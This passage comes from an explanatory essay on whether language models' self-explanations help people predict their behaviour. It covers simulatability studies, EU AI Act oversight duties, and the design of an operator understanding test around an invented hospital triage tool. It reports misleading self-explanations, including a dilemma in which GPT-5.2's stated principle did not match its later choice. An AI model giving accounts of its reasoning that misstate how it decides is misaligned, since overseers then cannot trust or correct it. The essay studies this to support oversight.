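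Participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it included a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed something that wasn't in the explanation. One item asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no, explaining that trophies have the wrong shape and weight and would get damaged. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. From the explanation, a reader could expect the model to answer yes, because the shape is now right, or no, because the trophies might still get damaged.

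Persuasive details in other explanations distracted people. One participant noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how people could abandon a correct first guess.

### Normalised simulatability gain

The most optimistic evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were real records turned into short descriptions, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave her job. The rest were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The two records in a pair differed in at most two details. Using real records avoided impossible combinations, such as a company executive on an entry-level salary.

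For each pair, the model under test judged one case and explained its judgement. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of the second case, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations by normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations) / (1 − accuracy without explanations)

The numerator is the ordinary gain and the denominator is the largest gain possible, so NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produced. It is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no difference and negative if they make predictions worse.

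For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them:

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.0955 / 0.275 ≈ 0.35

In 1,000 predictions, there would be 275 mistakes without explanations and about 180 with them, a reduction of about 35 per cent.

Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, but accuracy rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points. NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 43 per cent for predicting diabetes but 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an NSG of −30 per cent on the dilemmas.

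Some of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect small differences between cases to change the model's judgement. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in between 17 and 39 per cent of cases where the judgement stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. A general warning not to expect so many changes might have had some of the same effect.

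### Explanations written by another model

An explanation could help prediction just by giving sensible reasons for an answer, whether or not they were the model's own. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If models have special knowledge of how they reach their answers, their own explanations should help prediction more than the replacements do.

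| Models whose answers the predictors had to predict | NSG with self-explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations worked better than other models' explanations in all five families, and the differences were too consistent to be chance. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude's mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the paired case, the employee had more education and had been with the company longer. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's new answer right when they saw its own explanation and wrong when they saw Claude's.

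Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But another model's explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where using a model's own explanations instead added only about one correct prediction per hundred. The other model had no access to how the first reached its answer, so a high NSG on its own is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. An explanation can help with prediction mostly because language models tend to reach the same answer for similar reasons.

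### Misleading self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues call a self-explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from about 6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. It was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to choose to continue again, but it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle was reasonable, and nothing in the explanation suggested that the victims' sex might matter.

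Some explanations labelled "highly misleading" probably misled nobody. The label requires only that all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, and they may all have been wrong before reading it too. Other failures may be due to randomness in the model's answers. For one model, Qwen 3 32B, even a predictor who always knew its most common answer would reach an estimated NSG of only 78 per cent. Its explanations achieved 36 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

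Even so, a rate of 6 or 7 per cent would matter at the bank. If the loan officer reads 50 self-explanations a day, three or four could mislead her about how the model would treat a similar applicant, and those may look no different from the rest.

### Why the results from 2023 and 2026 differ

| | Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Hong and Roth, 2026 | Mayne and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that explained themselves | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 | 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
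| Test questions | Written to follow from the explanation | Altered or model-written follow-ups | Mostly real records that differ in one or two details |
| Measure | Precision | Gain in accuracy | Share of possible gain |
| Baseline without explanations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who predicted | People on one task, GPT-4 on another | 28 people and two models | Five models |

The pessimistic and optimistic papers report similar accuracy but compare it with different baselines. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that inferences from GPT-4's explanations were right 81 to 84 per cent of the time on general-knowledge questions, which they considered low compared with a perfect score. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues found that predictions of GPT-5.2 with explanations were right 82 per cent of the time, which they considered encouraging compared with accuracy without explanations. The two figures are not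 strictly comparable, because the earlier one leaves out questions on which the explanation had no bearing. Still, both assessments can be correct, because explanations can improve predictions and leave about one in five wrong.

Better models may have contributed to the change in tone. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's in 2023, and the smallest models had some of the lowest NSG scores in 2026. But the change can be explained without better models, because Hong and Roth found large gains for model judges using explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same two models that Chen and colleagues had criticised.

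The test questions differed too. Predicting a model's answer about a distant case can depend more on what the model knows than on its explanation. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs. Pairs of nearly identical patients mostly avoid this problem, but they test only whether an explanation helps with cases very similar to the original. When Mayne and colleagues allowed one model's paired cases to differ in up to five details, its NSG fell.

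The positive findings may not generalise. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), five language models tried to predict how two others would behave when their input changed. The two models' ordinary self-explanations did not improve the predictions. After researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its different mix of tasks may explain why its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues.

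### Whether a model can stand in for a human reader

Researchers use models as predictors because people are slow and expensive. Mayne and colleagues needed five predictions for each of thousands of cases, with and without explanations, for 18 models. Neither their study nor the one from August checked its main result on people.

Two other studies did find that models agree well with people. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between people. On news summaries, Limpijankit and colleagues found average agreement of 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people, and 0.54 between people. On medical answers, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74.

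In both studies, however, people followed detailed instructions for a narrow task. In the 2023 study, they had to pass an exam before taking part, and then judged what a text logically implied. In the 2025 study, they checked whether a text contained particular pieces of information. Good agreement on such tasks does not show that a model will read an explanation the way an operator does when she has to predict what a system will do next.

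Hong and Roth gave people that less restricted task, and the model judges agreed poorly with them. The weaker judge gave the same yes/no answer as people about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The stronger judge was no better a substitute for people, averaging 57 per cent agreement across the seven types of question.

A model might get more from an explanation than a person does because it doesn't get tired or skim. It has also learned from much of the same text as the model it is predicting, so it may share the beliefs needed to fill gaps in the explanation. But an operator who has worked with one model for months might notice patterns that a predictor reading one explanation at a time would miss.

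When an explanation improves a model predictor's predictions, it contains something useful for prediction, but people may not find it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, half the participants learned almost nothing from a fully correct heatmap. Of the studies here, only Hong and Roth's compared people's predictions with and without self-explanations, and its participants were students predicting answers to trivia questions, not operators predicting a system they used at work.

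## How could an organisation test an operator's understanding?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the bank a legal reason to ask whether its loan officer understands the system. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee every high-risk system. Under Article 14(4), the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the overseers to do five things:

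- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Here the deployer is the bank, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

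These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

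The same regulation softened Article 4, which already required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support that literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26, as adopted in 2024, describes a test of understanding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it and training material, but no heading mentions a test of whether overseers understand the system. An international document, ISO's *Guidance for human oversight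 of AI systems*, is in the final steps of production. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. For now, a bank that wants to test its officers has to design the test itself.

### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. (This is not the Langer of the photocopier experiment.) The first is a checklist, with items such as "the overseer has received adequate training" or "there is a stop button". An auditor can complete it quickly, but the loan officer could attend the training and learn nothing. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers measure whether they detect and override bad outputs. This comes much closer to the purpose of the law, but it takes money and expertise in running studies,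 and results from lending may not apply to hiring.

Neither approach settles how often to repeat the check, or what counts as a correct decision when people disagree about fairness. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. They suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives unclear results. Waiting for unclear results may be too late when testing understanding, because a checklist can clearly show that every officer attended the course without showing what they learned.

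Checklists are still easier to produce than tests of understanding. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for companies that build recruitment tools. The paper leaves empirical evaluation to future work.

A further weakness of the requirement on automation bias is that it covers only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the causes of the bias include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task and the design of the screen. A warning won't give the loan officer more time when she has thirty files left on a Friday. The bank controls her workload and training, but Article 14 addresses the provider, which may conclude that it only has to send a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier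 argue that this reading is wrong because the article requires oversight to be effective.

A lack of awareness is also hard to prove. If the officer accepts one bad recommendation, she may have made a reasonable mistake. An investigator would need to examine many of her decisions and know which recommendations were right. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might use time stamps to see how long an overseer spent on each case. They also warn that efforts to reduce the bias can lead people to reject good outputs. Counting only the bad recommendations the officer accepted would miss this, so an evaluator should measure discrimination, which also counts the good ones she rejects.

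Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, but outsiders can observe only procedures, such as a record that someone attended training. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that overseers lose this capability when the system is good, presumably because they get little practice at overruling it. That is plausible, but he assumes it in his mathematical model of liability law and does not measure it. He also cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help.

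### Stopping the task to ask questions

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, met a similar problem with pilots. A fully certified pilot can still lose track of what her aircraft is doing. Researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*, and one way to measure situation awareness is a freeze-probe test. The best known is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s.

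The pilot flies a simulator, which stops at a moment she can't predict. The screens go blank, and she answers questions at three levels: what is happening, what it means, and what will happen next. The examiner marks her answers against the simulator's own record, and the flight resumes. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah later adapted the three levels to explainable AI. For a nurse using a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the questions might be:

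1. "How has the tool classed the patient in bed four?"
2. "Which of her readings led it to do that?"
3. "If her blood pressure falls to 85, will the tool change its answer?"

The third question is a counterfactual simulation test given in the middle of a shift. A nurse who would answer it correctly in a quiet room may get it wrong after six interruptions, and a freeze probe can reveal this.

Blanking the screens makes a freeze probe partly a memory test, so some researchers leave the displays on and time the answers instead. Interruptions may also change how people work, since a nurse who expects questions about the tool will watch it more closely. A hospital can't freeze a real emergency department, so it needs a simulator or a replay of an old shift. Freeze probes are a useful addition to a test of understanding, but they yield only a few answers an hour, too few to show which kinds of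 case a person gets wrong.

### A test for a triage tool

The hospital, the tool and the scores in this example are invented. The tool uses an emergency patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and main complaint to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. It labels patients who score 50 or more "urgent" and the rest "can wait".

The hospital knows of two ways the tool fails. Heart drugs called beta-blockers can keep a patient's pulse slow even when she is in shock, so the tool labels some very ill people "can wait". It also labels some healthy athletes "urgent", because it treats their naturally slow pulse as a danger sign.

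The hospital picks 60 past patients whom the nurse has never seen. Within each group, the tool labelled ten "urgent" and ten "can wait".

| Cases | How the hospital picks them | Tool's label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 typical | Ordinary patients with scores far from 50 | 20 of 20 |
| 20 near the decision boundary | Patients with scores between 45 and 55 | 10 of 20 |
| 20 known failures | Ten patients on beta-blockers and ten athletes | 0 of 20 |

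The test then has six steps:

1. The nurse fills in a questionnaire on how far she trusts the tool.
2. She predicts the tool's label for each of the 60 cases, and says how sure she is, from 50 to 100 per cent.
3. She trains on other cases, with the tool's explanations.
4. She predicts the labels of 60 new cases chosen in the same way, without explanations on the screen, and again says how sure she is.
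5. She sees the tool's labels for those cases in a new order and says which ones she would override.
6. She fills in the trust questionnaire again, before she learns her scores.

The test set is balanced, so a nurse who always answers "urgent" will score 30 out of 60, as will a nurse who ignores the tool and gives the correct label for every patient. The hospital can mark the predictions by running the tool, but it needs doctors to establish the correct labels, which it uses to choose the cases and mark the overrides in step 5.

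Half the nurses should take the two sets of cases in the opposite order, in case one set is harder. Some nurses should train on the same cases without explanations. If they improve as much as the others, the gain came from practice and not the explanations.

The trust questionnaire should leave out statements about understanding or predictability, because the trust score would then partly measure how well nurses feel they understand the tool. It would help to ask about different kinds of patient separately, since a nurse may sensibly trust the tool with broken wrists and distrust it with patients on beta-blockers.

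### What one nurse's score can show

Suppose the nurse correctly predicts 45 of the 60 labels after training, or 75 per cent. Another 60 cases of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different score, so the hospital needs a range for her true accuracy. One good method is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share she got right and *n* is the number of cases, the 95 per cent interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

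For a shorter test on which she got 15 of 20 right, this gives:

(0.75 + 0.096 ± 0.213) / 1.192 = 0.53 to 0.89

Her true accuracy could be from about 53 to 89 per cent, so she might be barely better than a coin toss or very good. If she got 45 of 60 right, the share would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 63 to 84 per cent.

Even 60 cases are too few to judge many nurses. If the hospital wants nurses to predict at least 80 per cent of labels on this mix of cases, a score of 55 or more puts the whole confidence interval above that standard, and a score of 41 or less puts it all below. A score between 42 and 54 doesn't settle whether a nurse meets the standard, and the fair response is to give her more cases. To estimate an accuracy of about 75 per cent to within 5 percentage points either way, the hospital would need roughly 290 cases.

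The total can also hide the difference that matters most:

| Correct predictions | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Cases near the boundary | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Known failures | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Total | 45 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

Suppose 80 per cent of the department's patients are typical, 15 per cent are near the boundary and 5 per cent belong to the failure types. On these scores, the second nurse would correctly predict about 95 per cent of the tool's labels at work, and the first about 90 per cent. But the second nurse is less likely to anticipate the tool sending a patient in shock to the waiting room. The hospital should therefore set a separate standard for the failure cases. It should also be cautious about ranking these two nurses, because with only 20 cases their intervals, 39 to 78 per cent and 18 to 57 per cent, overlap.

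Comparing the nurse's confidence in her answers with her score shows how well she judges her own understanding. Near the boundary, a tiny change in a reading can flip the label, so nobody should be very sure of an answer there. If the first nurse is about 65 per cent sure of those answers and gets 70 per cent right, her confidence is roughly accurate. If she is 90 per cent sure of her answers on the known failures and gets 60 per cent right, she has a false belief about the tool and is unlikely to ask for help with it.

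### Why a group's average does not certify one person

Suppose 30 nurses take the test and their average score rises by 12 percentage points after they see the explanations. If the individual gains have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average gain runs from about 7.5 to 16.5 points. If the nurses who trained without explanations gained nothing, the hospital would have good evidence that the explanations help its nurses in general.

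The organisation would know much less about any one nurse. A nurse who went from 38 correct predictions to 45 also gained about 12 points, but the interval for her gain runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 28. She may have learned a lot or been lucky in the second set.

An average can also hide a split between people who learned a lot and people who learned almost nothing, as it did in Baer and colleagues' experiment. A published study, or a vendor's trial at another hospital, can help the hospital decide whether to buy an explanation tool but can't show that a particular nurse understands it.

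### Reading the score and the trust together

Trust questionnaires have no natural pass mark, so the hospital has to decide which scores count as high. A sensible reference point is how well the tool has performed for each kind of patient.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | Let her use the tool as normal. Check that her trust is lower for the failure types than for typical patients. | Ask her what she has seen. She may have found a fault that the hospital missed. If not, show her the tool's record. |
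| **Low score** | Do not count her as an overseer yet. Train her on the failures, and have a colleague check the tool's "can wait" labels until she passes. | Train her too, and look at how many correct labels she has been overriding. |

A nurse with a low score and high trust needs the quickest response, because she is likely to accept a dangerous label. Her trust may still be reasonable if, like the hospital pharmacist, she relies on the tool because experts audit it. But in that case the auditors are overseeing the tool, and the hospital shouldn't claim that she is.

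An operator with a high score may have good reason for low trust. If the nurse distrusts the tool only with patients on beta-blockers, her attitude doesn't need correcting. Her overrides in step 5 help to show whether her distrust is harmless, which it is if she rejects the wrong labels and accepts the right ones.

### When to test again

A model update is the clearest reason to retest. The hospital can do part of the retest without the nurse by running the new version on the old 60 cases and marking her old predictions against the new labels. If nine labels have changed and she had predicted all nine correctly, her score falls from 45 to 36, which shows that her knowledge of the tool is out of date.

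This can happen even when the update is an improvement. Suppose the new version correctly handles patients on beta-blockers. A nurse who learned to override the old version's "can wait" labels for those patients will now override good advice, and the better she understood the old version, the more consistently she will do it.

The hospital should also retest when its patients change, for example when it begins to admit children. The new test needs cases from the new group, because the nurse's score on adult cases doesn't show how well the nurse understands the system when it is used on children. Slower changes, such as an ageing local population, are easier to miss, so the hospital could compare each year's patients with the ones it used to build the test.

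The third reason is long disuse. A nurse who returns after a year's leave may have forgotten how the tool behaves, even if neither the tool nor the patients have changed. If Bauer is right, a nurse who has used a very accurate tool for a year without needing to override it may also have lost some skill. Nobody has established how quickly this happens, so any fixed interval between tests is a guess. The hospital could retest a few nurses every month and shorten the interval if their scores are falling.

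### Cost, coaching and rare failures

At 45 seconds a case, 60 cases take 45 minutes. Two sittings for 30 nurses take 45 hours of staff time, plus the training, and a retest needs only one sitting. Choosing the cases and agreeing on the correct labels would probably take more time, but the hospital could share that work with other hospitals that use the same tool. A small clinic might have to rely on a test from the vendor, which has an interest in making it easy, so the clinic should at least add cases from its own records where the tool failed. A test like this isn't worth the effort where mistakes do little harm.

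Nurses will talk about the test, and trainers will prepare them for it. This helps if trainers explain why the tool misses shock in patients on beta-blockers, which the hospital wants nurses to know. But nurses might only learn a shortcut such as "if you see beta-blockers, answer 'can wait'". The typical cases should therefore include a few patients on beta-blockers whose blood pressure is so low that the tool correctly labels them "urgent". Nurses who have learned only the shortcut will get these wrong. The hospital can also draw each test from a bank of several hundred cases to stop people memorising answers.

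The most serious objection is that the test may not show whether a nurse can predict rare failures. Even a nurse who correctly predicts all 20 known failures may be unreliable, because someone who gets 14 per cent of such cases wrong would still get 20 in a row right about one time in 20. Failures also make up a third of the test cases but only one in 20 of the department's real patients, and research on baggage screening has found that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Airports deal with this by occasionally inserting a fake image of a weapon into the scans that their staff check. A hospital shouldn't add fake patients to a live queue, but it could hide a few old failures in a long replay of an ordinary shift.

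None of this covers a failure that nobody has discovered. A nurse who knows that the tool relies heavily on pulse may foresee trouble with a new drug that slows the heart, while one who has only memorised the two known failure types will not. The hospital could test whether nurses can foresee unfamiliar failures by leaving one failure type out of the training and including it in the test. It also needs to record overrides and near misses so that staff can add examples of new failures to the next test.
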